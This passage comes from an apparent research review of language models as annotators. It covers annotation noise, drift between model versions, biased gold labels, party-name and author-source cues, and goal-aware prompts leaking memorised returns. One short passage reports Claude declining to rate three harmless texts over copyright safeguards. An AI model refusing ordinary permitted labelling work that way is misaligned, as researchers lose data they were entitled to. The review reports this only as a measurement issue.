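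She should also check how often labels change when the prompt stays the same. Services such as ChatGPT can give varying answers even when the user sets their randomness to zero, as Li, Papay and Klinger note in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025). If two runs of the same prompt disagree on 6% of the tweets, a change rate of 7% between two prompts is weak evidence that changing the prompt had an effect. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers for every combination of prompt, text and model, which let them compare distributions of answers. Doing this for 5,000 tweets would take half a million requests per prompt, so most researchers would have to use a sample.

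The timing of the runs also matters. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. She should therefore mix the two sets of copies together rather than label one on Monday and the other on Tuesday.

Repeating a measurement makes the estimate steadier but can't remove a bias present in every run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) makes this point about essay scoring, where averaging repeated scores from one model made them more consistent but not more accurate.

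Adding a sentence to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, which might affect the labels whatever the sentence says. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave models facts about research proposals before asking for scores, and irrelevant facts in a control condition. For one pair of models, the irrelevant facts disturbed the comparison at least as much as the relevant ones. Without the control, Zhang and Yang might have attributed an effect of the format to the content.

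*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) used a similar control to test whether models penalise scientists for admitting weaknesses. Guo deleted the stated limitations from one copy of each of 21 papers and the same length of background text from another, then compared the models' scores. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. One of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored the same four papers as accepts in both versions.

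Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the instructions. An author's name might help someone guess her views on abortion, so it could affect the answer if the task is to guess what she believes. It shouldn't affect the answer if the task is to label the stance expressed in her tweet. A paired test therefore depends on a codebook that makes the detail irrelevant.

### Drift between model versions

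In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Between the two versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to a set of opinion questions changed. When they ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so randomness explains little of the difference. On a medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed, but its accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% because the June version corrected some of the March version's mistakes while making new ones.

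"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% for the March 2023 version to 51.1% for the June version, largely because the model switched to one default answer. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning and called nearly every number composite. Half of the numbers were composite, so it scored about 50%, and the drop doesn't show a comparable loss of mathematical ability.

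Much newer models also drift. Guo had models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, and counted how many they rated 3 or 4 on a four-point scale, the ratings that lean toward acceptance. With the same prompt and the same 183 papers, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, rated 62% of the papers 3 or 4, while Opus 5.5, from September, did so for 10%. Ninety-five papers dropped below 3, and none rose to 3 or above.

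On a smaller set, 15 of 22 papers moved down between the versions, while running either version again moved only one paper across the acceptance line, so the change is far too large and one-sided to be noise. Even when both models were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the smaller set and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in about 24% of all initial reviews for the conference, so neither version is an obvious substitute for a human reviewer.

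Opus 5.5 may be harsher because it finds more real problems, which would be a difference in skill rather than in the values Anthropic trained into it. In another of Guo's comparisons, which put both models' reviews into the same neutral wording, Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for Opus 4.6. A separate model judged that the papers' text supported 83% of the newer model's criticisms and 87% of the older one's. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, though he registered the test on the 183 papers before running it.

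Newer models are sometimes more lenient than older ones. Zhang and Yang compared neighbouring versions in three open-weight model families and found that Qwen became more lenient when scoring research proposals. Gemma became stricter on a small set built for testing, but the shift on a broader set was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each.

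Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change that an average would mix together. If every score moves by a similar amount but the items stay in the same order, a researcher can recalibrate. If items change places, she has to score the old material again with the new model. If the new model gives nearly every item the same score, she shouldn't use it for that task. Guo's two versions of Opus are closest to the first case, since their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points but their rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement). Some papers did change places, though.

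Outputs can drift even when the model name stays the same, because a provider can redirect some names to newer versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under such a name, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Outputs can also drift when researchers pin the version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one part of a pinned model's yes-or-no bias halved between June and August while another stayed the same, so a single summary score could have missed the change.

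*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends setting aside a fixed sample at the start of a project and scoring it again after every model update. The sample can be fairly small when the drift is large. In Sunkavalli's study, all five version changes shifted the essay scores, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100.

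### What a gold label is worth

FBR, FAR and accuracy all treat the gold labels as correct, but people often disagree about the right label. In an example from Li and colleagues, one annotator might label the sentence "the dog ran towards me" as joy and another as fear. Many datasets settle such cases by majority vote. If three of five annotators label the birthday tweet "against" and two label it "none", the gold label is "against", and a model that answers "none" is scored as wrong even though two annotators chose the same label.

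One way to judge how well a model agrees with people is to compare it with how well people agree with one another. Across more than 36,000 ICLR submissions, Guo found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. If a model's ratings correlated that weakly with a single reviewer's, a human replacement might do no better. In *Beyond frequency measures* (2026), experts and models judged whether scientific terms had changed meaning, and two experts agreed with each other no more than an expert agreed with a model.

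This is a reason to distrust small differences in accuracy on hard tasks, but errors that all lean in the same direction are still a problem.

Li and colleagues kept the disagreement in their data by comparing the spread of human answers with the spread of model answers. They also gave each version of the instructions for a text to ten people, to test whether rewording affects human annotators too. Changing the set of available labels shifted the answers of both people and models. People were less sensitive than models to typing errors and reversed label order, although reversing the order still had a significant effect on their ratings of offensiveness. So a model that reacts to a new set of labels isn't necessarily showing its default values, since people given the same labels might also have changed their answers.

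Gold labels can also be consistently biased. Casanova and colleagues note that the standard Jigsaw dataset of online comments has a known tendency to label African American English as toxic. A model that correctly treats those comments as harmless would get a higher FBR and look lenient, while one that reproduced the annotators' prejudice would score well.

To check whether such bias explained their results, they repeated part of the analysis on a second Jigsaw dataset, designed to reduce bias in labels for comments about particular groups. The main pattern remained, and new prompts corrected fewer than half of each model's mistakes. They still say their results measure how closely the models follow each dataset's labelling policy, and they don't claim that the policies are right.

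Sunkavalli is similarly cautious about the human essay scores, which came from practice platforms that gave no information about individual graders. He uses the human average only to set the zero point of his scale. Measuring the models against their own average instead left their order unchanged, and the harshest and most lenient were still 219 points apart. The human scores are therefore needed to judge whether a model is too harsh, but not to show that the models disagree.

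## Comparisons of model labels with human labels

### The case for models as annotators

Researchers began using language models as annotators because the models did well in early comparisons with people. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with people who label texts for small payments through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. ChatGPT's accuracy exceeded theirs by about 25% on average across four datasets, according to the summary by Puschmann and Meyer (2026) in *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*.

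Most crowd workers have little training in the task, so they aren't a very demanding standard for comparison. Törnberg's *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers at Annotating Political Social Media Messages* (2025) compared models with expert coders. Puschmann and Meyer describe his findings more cautiously than the title does, saying that ChatGPT was faster than human annotators and in some cases more accurate and reliable. Törnberg has also warned that models are prone to bias and misunderstandings, and he wants researchers to check them against human labels. *Rethinking stance detection*, a 2025 research agenda, cites another comparison in which models and human annotators identified stances about equally well.

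Puschmann and Meyer tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 3.3 70B and two much smaller classifiers on German news texts. The hardest task was to decide whether a paragraph supported, opposed or was neutral toward a climate measure or protest movement. Five people coded each of the 264 paragraphs, and they often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was between 0.54 and 0.62). The three language models matched the majority label 72% to 76% of the time, compared with 62% and 50% for the small classifiers. That is respectable for a task on which trained people disagree so much, but it doesn't show that the models match people, because Puschmann and Meyer did not score individual coders in the same way.

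On two easier tasks, Claude was right 87% of the time, but it overcounted on one and undercounted on the other. When it judged whether a text was political, it found 97% of the political texts (its recall), and 82% of the texts it called political were political (its precision). Recall divided by precision is the ratio of the model's count to the true count, so Claude overcounted political texts by about 18%. When it judged whether an article concerned a given issue, such as inflation, its recall was 82% and its precision 99%, so its count was about 17% too low. GPT-4o and Llama also overcounted on the first task and undercounted on the second.

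Neither error looks like caution or political bias. Puschmann and Meyer's codebook defined "political" rather narrowly, and a model with a broader everyday sense of the word would label too many texts political even if its values played no part. The scores for these two tasks come only from texts on which the human coders agreed, so they probably overstate how well the models perform.

### Opposite errors on harmful labels

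In a 2026 audit, Kotte looked for errors that a model's values might explain. He or she tested three small open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct) on six tasks from TweetEval, a standard collection of labelled tweets. Three of the tasks are sensitive (hate speech, offensive language and stance on abortion) and three are less so (sentiment, emotion and irony). Each task had 280 to 860 tweets, and each model did each task with four different prompts.

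With a neutral prompt, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the tweets that people had labelled offensive and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. This under-use of a harmful label is called leniency bias. Mistral and Qwen showed the opposite pattern, overcorrection, on hate speech. Mistral missed only 5.1% of the hateful tweets but flagged 60.4% of the harmless ones, and Qwen missed 6.5% and flagged 53.3%. A researcher who relied on Mistral would report that 75.2% of the tweets were hateful, compared with 43% under the human labels.

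The direction of the models' errors changes with the task, so Zephyr can't be called permissive in general, or the other two strict. On offensive language, Mistral missed 31.2% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the others, and Qwen's errors also leaned toward missing offensive tweets. On hate speech, Zephyr had high error rates in both directions, and the errors cancelled out in the total. A general caution about harmful content would probably make each model lean the same way on both tasks.

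Part of this may be due to Kotte's task instruction, which told the models to choose between "non-hate" and "hate speech" without defining either. A model that counts any crude insult as hate speech would flag far too many tweets under a narrower human definition. The excess might therefore come from a difference in definitions rather than a bias toward caution.

### The missing opposition to abortion

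On abortion, all three models labelled fewer tweets "against" than people did. People had labelled 67.5% of the 280 tweets "against", 16.4% "favour" and 16.1% "none". With the neutral prompt, Zephyr labelled 27.9% "against", and Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9%. Zephyr labelled 78 tweets "against" and people labelled 189, so Zephyr must have given another label to at least 111 of those 189. A political scientist relying on Zephyr would think that a minority of the tweets opposed abortion, when by the human labels opposing tweets outnumber supporting ones by about four to one.

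Kotte calls this neutrality bias and reports that the tweets missing from "against" moved toward "none". But the audit gives only each model's share of "against" labels, so readers can't check how many tweets went to "none" rather than "favour". The split matters because a move to "none" fits a reluctance to attribute strong views to people, while a move to "favour" would suggest that the models misread the tweets or lean toward one side.

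Comparing sensitive tasks with less sensitive ones gives a rough check on whether sensitivity causes these errors, and the results are mixed. Zephyr's macro-F1 was 0.804 on irony and 0.472 on abortion, which fits that explanation. But Mistral scored about the same on irony (0.624) as on hate speech (0.622), and there is no obvious reason to be cautious about irony, so some of the errors surely come from small models being bad at the task.

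### What changing the prompt did

Kotte tried three prompts besides the neutral one. The safety prompt described the model as a responsible assistant "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm". The depersonalised prompt described it as a deterministic text-classification function. The step-by-step prompt let it reason briefly before answering. The table shows the share of tweets that each model labelled "against" abortion or as hate speech with each prompt.

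| Prompt | Against abortion: Zephyr | Against abortion: Mistral | Against abortion: Qwen | Hate speech: Zephyr | Hate speech: Mistral | Hate speech: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Safety | 25.0% | 37.1% | 46.1% | 40.4% | 70.0% | 68.6% |
| Depersonalised | 28.2% | 38.2% | 47.1% | 36.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Step-by-step | 29.6% | 53.9% | 40.7% | 47.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
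| Human labels, for comparison | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 43.0% |

No prompt brought any model's count of opposition close to the human count. The best result, Mistral's with the step-by-step prompt, was still 13.6 points too low, and the worst, Zephyr's with the safety prompt, was 42.5 points too low. Several of the differences are tiny. For example, Qwen's rise from 43.9% to 46.1% with the safety prompt was a difference of six tweets.

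The safety prompt lowered Mistral's estimate of opposition by almost seven points. The value stated in the prompt may have influenced the labels, but the prompts also differed in another way. The neutral prompt told the model that it was labelling text "for a research dataset", and the other three prompts omitted that phrase. Mistral's estimate fell nearly as far with the depersonalised prompt, which mentions no values. Removing the research purpose may therefore have mattered as much as adding the safety language, and Kotte's design can't separate the two effects.

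Step-by-step reasoning helped Mistral on abortion but made Qwen slightly worse. It improved Zephyr's hate-speech labels but made its total less accurate. Zephyr's false benign rate fell from 0.316 to 0.202, while its total went from exactly right to four points too high because fewer of its errors cancelled out. By a rough calculation from those figures, Zephyr mislabelled about 106 tweets instead of 136.

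Kotte acknowledges the audit's limits. The abortion result rests on 280 tweets about one topic from one platform, and he doesn't analyse which kinds of tweet were mislabelled. Larger commercial models might show weaker or different biases. The audit is also a preprint by a single researcher.

### Falling back on a default label

There is some evidence of neutrality bias on another subject and in another language. Rogers and Zhang (2024) used language models to analyse Chinese social media posts about the war in Ukraine. Puschmann and Meyer report that the models labelled posts neutral more often than human coders did, which Rogers and Zhang called a "bias toward neutrality".

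*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026), a larger project on Bengali comments, seems at first to show the same thing. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled more than 58,000 comments from six social media platforms by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm. People labelled 500 of the comments for comparison and rated 316 of them neutral in sentiment. ChatGPT rated 446 neutral, Gemini 460 and Grok 470. On average, the four models missed about 80% of the comments that people had labelled hateful and 75% of those labelled sarcastic. Pramanik and colleagues call this overuse of a few default labels "instruction-induced label collapse".

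The name is apt, because the instructions asked for much of the neutral labeling. They told both people and models to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" whenever a comment was unclear. People applied this rule less often, but the models' prompt also told them to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate". A model that follows such an instruction isn't showing leakage, so the excess of neutral labels is better evidence that models take the rule very literally than that they prefer neutrality without being asked.

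Claude, by contrast, labeled only 173 comments neutral, far fewer than people did, and 231 negative, compared with 90 for people. It labeled 33 comments sarcastic and people labeled 35, although these may not be the same comments. Pramanik and colleagues describe the collapse as a failure common to all the models, but their counts for Claude contradict this.

They also suggest that safety training makes models reluctant to label comments hateful or sarcastic. That is plausible for "hateful", but it's hard to see why safety training would discourage a model from calling a comment sarcastic. The rule to answer "No" when unsure would explain the reluctance to use either label.

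### Whether errors follow a political side

A left-leaning model might misjudge right-wing authors more often than left-wing ones. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024) tested for this in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*. They ran GPT-3.5 and seven open models with four prompts on three collections of texts: news articles, tweets about causes such as feminism and abortion, and tweets about candidates in the 2016 American presidential election. They classed the human labels as left-leaning or right-leaning (for example, support for Hillary Clinton counted as left) and scored the models separately on each group.

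Every collection showed a gap between left- and right-leaning stances, but it did not always favour the same side. On the tweets about causes, the models scored higher on left-leaning stances in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and prompt. On the tweets about candidates, they scored higher on right-leaning stances in 24 of 32. The scores for the news articles favour the left, but the signs of the paper's test statistics indicate the opposite, so the direction is uncertain. A simple preference for the left would not explain why the gap reverses between collections.

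Another problem is that every right-leaning stance in the tweets about causes is labeled "against" and every left-leaning one is labeled "for". A model that uses "against" too rarely would look politically biased on these tweets even if it had no political bias. The result agrees with Kotte's finding on abortion, but TweetEval took its abortion tweets from this same collection, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

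Tone is another possible cause. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that the sentiment of a text influenced the stance models assigned to it. A model that mistakes a cheerful tone for support could label "Every child deserves a birthday" as "favour". That would lower the count of opposition even if the model had no political leaning and no tendency towards caution. The subject probably matters as well, since the same paper found relatively large biases on the legalisation of abortion, the feminist movement, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

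Ng and colleagues also asked the models to reason about a text's political bias before labelling its stance. Compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, this raised the average score on the candidate tweets from 0.48 to 0.52, left it at 0.57 on the causes and lowered it from 0.49 to 0.34 on the news articles. Asking a model to consider political bias is apparently not enough to make it label political texts better, at least with models of that generation.

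### Whose judgments the models resemble

Annotators disagree partly because their backgrounds differ, and a model can agree with some groups more than others. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) studied this using American data that recorded each annotator's gender, race, age, occupation and education. GPT-4o and Claude rated 1,500 texts for offensiveness and 3,717 for politeness on five-point scales. The researchers compared each rating with those of three people who had rated the same text.

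When the prompt gave the models no identity, their ratings were closer to those of White annotators than to those of Black annotators, by 0.22 points for GPT-4o and 0.19 for Claude on offensiveness, and by about 0.15 for both on politeness. On offensiveness, the models' ratings were also about 0.01 points further from an annotator's for each year of the annotator's age, which would add up to roughly 0.3 points over 30 years. Gender made no significant difference.

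These are small gaps on a five-point scale, and the annotators' backgrounds explained little of their disagreement with the models. Schäfer and colleagues could not identify a clear default persona. They also measured the size of the gaps but not their direction, so the result doesn't show whether the models rate texts as more or less offensive than Black annotators do. A researcher measuring how much abuse a group experiences would need to know the direction.

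The team then gave the models identities. Some prompts described a real annotator's demographic background, while others contained details that should not matter, such as height, zodiac sign, house number and favourite colour. The irrelevant details also changed the ratings, in some cases more than the demographic details did, but without any consistent pattern. Some of the change from the demographic prompts may therefore have come from adding text, whatever it said.

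The study also contains a rare example of a safeguard interrupting a labelling job. Claude failed to rate three texts because they named famous actors, which triggered its copyright protections. GPT-4o failed on 22, mostly because it answered in Polish when the text was in Polish. The team recorded all the failures as "not offensive" or "not polite" to keep the comparisons complete. This has little effect with 25 failures, but in a job with many refusals, the same rule would record many texts as harmless only because the model refused to rate them.

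### How a model can be accurate and still lean

The studies that praise models as annotators mostly report averages, which are a poor measure of performance on a rare class such as hate speech in the Bengali sample. Pramanik and colleagues' figures imply that an average model missed about 37 of the 46 hateful comments and wrongly flagged about five others, but was about 92% accurate overall.

Even when a class is not rare, a majority vote among several models can remove fewer errors than a vote among several people. Some of the people's mistakes are independent, so a vote can remove them, but a vote among models will not help much if they all make the same mistakes.

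In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) had four models label 2,459 replies to satirical and ordinary news videos on YouTube, using five prompts for each model. Human coders had already labeled these replies for an earlier study by Boukes, which compared responses to the two kinds of video. The 2025 paper concentrates on whether a reply was rational, meaning roughly whether it gave reasons. Accuracy was 84% or 85% for most combinations of model and prompt.

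All 20 combinations matched the human label on about 20% of the replies. If 20 annotators were each 85% accurate and erred independently, they would all match it on only about 4% (0.85 multiplied by itself 20 times). At least 13 of the 20 labels were right on about 80% of the replies, but if the errors were independent, this would be true of nearly every reply. The models were all right about the same easy replies, and many of them were wrong together about the harder ones. Of the team's four simulations, the best fit was one in which the annotators varied around the models' own most common answer on the harder replies, rather than around the human label.

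Most combinations also gave a significantly different prevalence from the human coders. With the prompts based on Boukes's codebook, GPT-4o and Qwen found too few rational replies, while a prompt based on a different study's instructions led the models to find more. For rationality, the combinations with higher F1 scores were further from the human coders' result when comparing satirical and ordinary videos.

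Some of the shared errors may be mistakes by the human coders, since 20 correct models would all disagree with a wrong human label. Stolwijk and colleagues think that noise in the human labels cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would already have lowered the F1 scores. "Rational" is not an obviously sensitive label. Models can share an annotation bias because they interpret the codebook the same way, even if the priorities that make them careful in conversation play no part.

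### Whether post-training is the cause

Hagendorff (2025) makes the most ambitious claim about post-training in *On the inevitability of left-leaning political bias in aligned language models*. Alignment here means training a model to follow human values, such as avoiding harm. According to Kotte's summary, Hagendorff argues that the aims of alignment may by their nature push models toward particular ideological views, which the title identifies as left-leaning. The argument has some force, because if left-wing positions put more weight on preventing harm and treating groups fairly, training a model toward those aims would also move it to the left.

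However, people disagree about what counts as harm, and opponents of abortion also believe they are preventing it. Even if the argument is right about a model's views, we can't infer from it how the model will label a tweet. A model that favours abortion rights could overlook implied opposition, or it could be unusually quick to spot it. Kotte interprets his result as a drift away from strong positions rather than a left-wing answer, but without the shares for "favour", either interpretation is possible.

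The obvious way to test the claim is to compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with its post-trained version. Rozado (2024) made a similar comparison for political opinions and, according to *MillStone* (2025), found that base models were relatively unbiased while fine-tuned models leaned left. This supports Hagendorff, but only for opinions.

Even the result about opinions should be interpreted cautiously. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models a popular political questionnaire in 14 languages and many formats. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted with the wording, the language and the answer format. The team also points out that a model answering at random will average out near the centre. A base model that barely understands the questionnaire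 could therefore look unbiased, and post-training might seem to create a leaning when it had only taught the model to answer the questions.

The text a model first learns from, in pretraining, can also affect its labels. According to Debevc and colleagues, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) traced political bias from this text into models' detection of hate speech and misinformation. A skewed label from a post-trained model may therefore come from the pretraining text rather than from post-training. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which used politicians' posts to assess models' political stances, found that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches models to follow instructions, did not consistently make those stances more stable.

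A researcher could test this more directly on one labelling task by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same tweets and checking whether the post-trained version has a higher false benign rate or uses the "none" label more often. But base models are poor at following instructions, so she would have to put worked examples in the prompt, and the two versions would still differ in skill as well as in values. It would be cleaner to post-train several copies of one base model in different ways and compare their errors.

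Kotte's audit treats the three models as having different bases, but Zephyr's developers built it by fine-tuning an earlier release of Mistral's own 7B model. Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct therefore have similar bases but different post-training. Zephyr wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless tweets as hate speech, while Mistral-Instruct flagged 60.4%. This is a good reason to suspect that post-training caused the gap, although the two base releases aren't identical. Post-training is also unlikely to have a single effect on labels, since Zephyr, the more heavily preference-trained of the two, used the hate speech label less.

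## Experiments that change one cue in the material or the stated purpose

Comparing Zephyr with Mistral-Instruct cannot settle why one flags more tweets as hateful, because the two models differ in too many ways. A cleaner method is to keep the model and the text the same and change a single cue, as in the paired test. Researchers have varied the party named in a political statement, the supposed author of a text and the stated purpose of a score.

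### A party name added to the same sentence

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) first ran the party experiment on people. They took 200 statements about immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013, removed every party label, and then randomly added a party name or none. One coder might read "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another read the same sentence with "Greens" after "We". Ten coders rated each statement's stance on immigration and multiculturalism as positive, negative, neutral or unclear. They rated statements as more positive with the Greens' name and more negative with the name of the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). Naming the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ) or the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) made no detectable difference.

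In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models received the same instructions as the people, and every request started a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Each person had seen only one version of a statement, but each model labelled all five, for 1,000 labels per run. The researchers ran the experiment ten times with the models' randomness set to zero and kept the most common label.

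To estimate the effect of each name, they used an ordered logistic regression, which suits labels with a natural order (here negative, neutral, positive). The regression places each statement on a hidden scale, and two cut points divide that scale into the three labels. A party name moves the statement along the scale by an amount b. If c is the upper cut point, then:

P(positive) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c − b))

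In the simplest version of the regression, c is 0.46 for GPT-3.5. With no party name, b is 0 and the chance of a positive label is about 39%. Adding the Greens' name makes b 0.56 and raises the chance to about 52%.

The values of b in the table come from a version of the regression that also accounts for each statement's content. The last two columns come from the simpler version and are averages over all the statements. The People's Party figures in those columns are rough calculations from its coefficient, which was not significant in the simpler version.

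| Party name added | People: b | Models: b | Models: change in "positive" labels | Models: change in "negative" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 | +13.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Social Democrats | 0.00 | 1.03 | +6.7 points | −5.6 points |
| People's Party | −0.09 | −0.37 | about −2 points | about +2 points |
| Freedom Party | −0.80 | −2.77 | −15.9 points | +17.2 points |

A researcher using these models to compare the Greens with the Freedom Party would find a gap of about 30 points in positive labels even if both parties had published the same 200 sentences.

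The effect varies widely across statements, which these averages don't show. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, puts the effect of the Greens' name at 45.6 points for the models and 22 points for people. The models' figure is for a statement of middling content, whose chance of a positive label rises from about 14% to about 60%. That chance can't change nearly as much for a statement that is already clearly positive or negative, so the average over all 200 statements is much smaller.

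Part of the gap between models and people may come from the models' consistency rather than a greater reliance on party names. The ten people disagreed with one another, and in this kind of regression such noise makes every coefficient smaller. But noise doesn't explain the result for the Social Democrats. People reacted to the Greens about half as strongly as the models did. If that were true for every party, people's coefficient for the Social Democrats would be about 0.5, but the human data rule out anything much above 0.4. For the People's Party it would be about −0.2, which the human data can't rule out. The claim that models react to centrist parties and people don't is therefore well supported only for the Social Democrats.

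The models' changes also went more consistently in one direction. When the Social Democrats' name appeared, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, while people changed theirs about equally in both directions. Sometimes the name affected the label more than the text did. With the Freedom Party's name, both OpenAI models changed labels from positive to neutral more often than people did.

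This makes it risky to check a model on one party's texts and trust it on another's. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 when statements were attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 when the same statements were attributed to the Freedom Party.

When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to ignore the party, party names still shifted the labels in the same directions. The shift toward "positive" for the two left-wing parties was larger than with the original prompt. The same happened when they asked the models to answer as an average citizen or as one with little information.

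They then tried 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects. Which party the prompt named made no systematic difference. However, when the prompt named any party, GPT-3.5 used "negative" more often than when it named none, and GPT-4o used it less often.

This evidence comes only from German-language texts about one country's politics, and the newest of the four models dates from 2024. Later models may react more or less strongly.

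### The same text from a different author

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, changed the supposed author instead. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested subjects. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition the prompt gave no source. In the others it attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models by name.

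When the prompt gave no source, the models' average agreement with the statements was above 90%, whichever model had written them. All four models agreed less when the prompt attributed a statement to "a person from China" than when it attributed it to "a person". The effect was largest for statements about international politics, where DeepSeek's agreement fell by about 24 points compared with no source, Grok's by 14 and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's fell by 4.5, which was not statistically significant. Across all subjects, DeepSeek again had the largest drop, at about 6 points.

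Some of the smaller drops may have little to do with China. Three of the four models also agreed less with a statement when told they had written it themselves, so naming any source may lower the ratings a little, but that can hardly explain a drop of 24 points.

The models don't seem to mark down Chinese authors on every subject. For Chinese authors, DeepSeek's agreement fell by 23 points on the war in Ukraine but rose by about 1 point on the war in Gaza, where it fell by 1.5 points for American authors. A general prejudice against Chinese people would not produce this pattern, so the penalty seems to depend on what the model associates with a nationality on a given subject.

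One example from DeepSeek suggests a cause. Grok had written a statement calling for the recognition of Taiwan as a sovereign state. DeepSeek gave it 85% when the prompt attributed it to "a person" and 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. In a similar case, DeepSeek gave a pro-independence statement 50% with no source and 0% when told that DeepSeek had written it, again citing One-China policy.

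A model's explanation of its own score may not be accurate, but this one fits the ratings, which fell to zero when the supposed source was Chinese. Without being asked, DeepSeek seems to have applied a rule about what Chinese speakers should say.

The task invited the models to give an opinion, so the result applies less directly to labelling than to jobs such as scoring the quality of arguments, where the model also has to evaluate the text.

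### One sentence about what the score is for

A researcher who strips names from her texts can still give the model a cue in her instructions. Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) tested this in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* using earnings calls, in which a company's executives discuss its results with investors. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts from S&P 500 companies and asked it to score each firm's business sentiment from −1 to 1 for a given month between January 2022 and December 2024.

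The experiment used two prompts. The "goal-blind" prompt asked only for the score. The "goal-aware" prompt added one sentence stating that the score would later go into a regression to predict the firm's stock return for that month. The executives' words were the same in both cases, so the extra sentence should not have changed the score.

The design depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. For GPT-4o-mini this is October 2023. The training text may describe what happened to a firm's shares in the months before then, but not after.

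Each month, Cao and colleagues ranked the firms by score and subtracted the average return of the bottom fifth from that of the top fifth. The table shows the monthly averages.

| Prompt | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-aware | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Goal-blind | 1.069% | 2.239% |
| Difference | 0.483 points | 0.030 points |

The extra sentence made the score appear to predict returns better, by about half a percentage point a month, but only for months that the training text could have covered. Before the cutoff, the gain came from the highest-scoring fifth, which earned 0.661% a month under the goal-aware prompt and 0.095% under the goal-blind one. The lowest-scoring fifth did about equally badly under both prompts.

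Cao and colleagues confirmed the result with a regression. They converted both scores to percentile ranks and estimated how well the difference between them predicted returns, controlling for the goal-blind score. Before the model's knowledge cutoff, the coefficient on the difference was 0.68, so firms that the extra sentence moved up the ranking tended to have higher returns than their goal-blind scores implied. After the cutoff, the coefficient was zero. The goal-blind score predicted returns about equally well in both periods, with coefficients of 1.28 and 1.27.

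They found a similar pattern when they asked the model to score competitive pressure and mentioned earnings instead of returns. Before the cutoff, the goal-aware prompt gave higher competition scores to firms that later reported weaker earnings, but this advantage disappeared afterwards. In this test the goal-blind score got worse too, with its coefficient shrinking from −0.46 to −0.12. That change isn't significant at the 5% level, but a goal-blind prompt may still let a model's memory of later events affect its scores.

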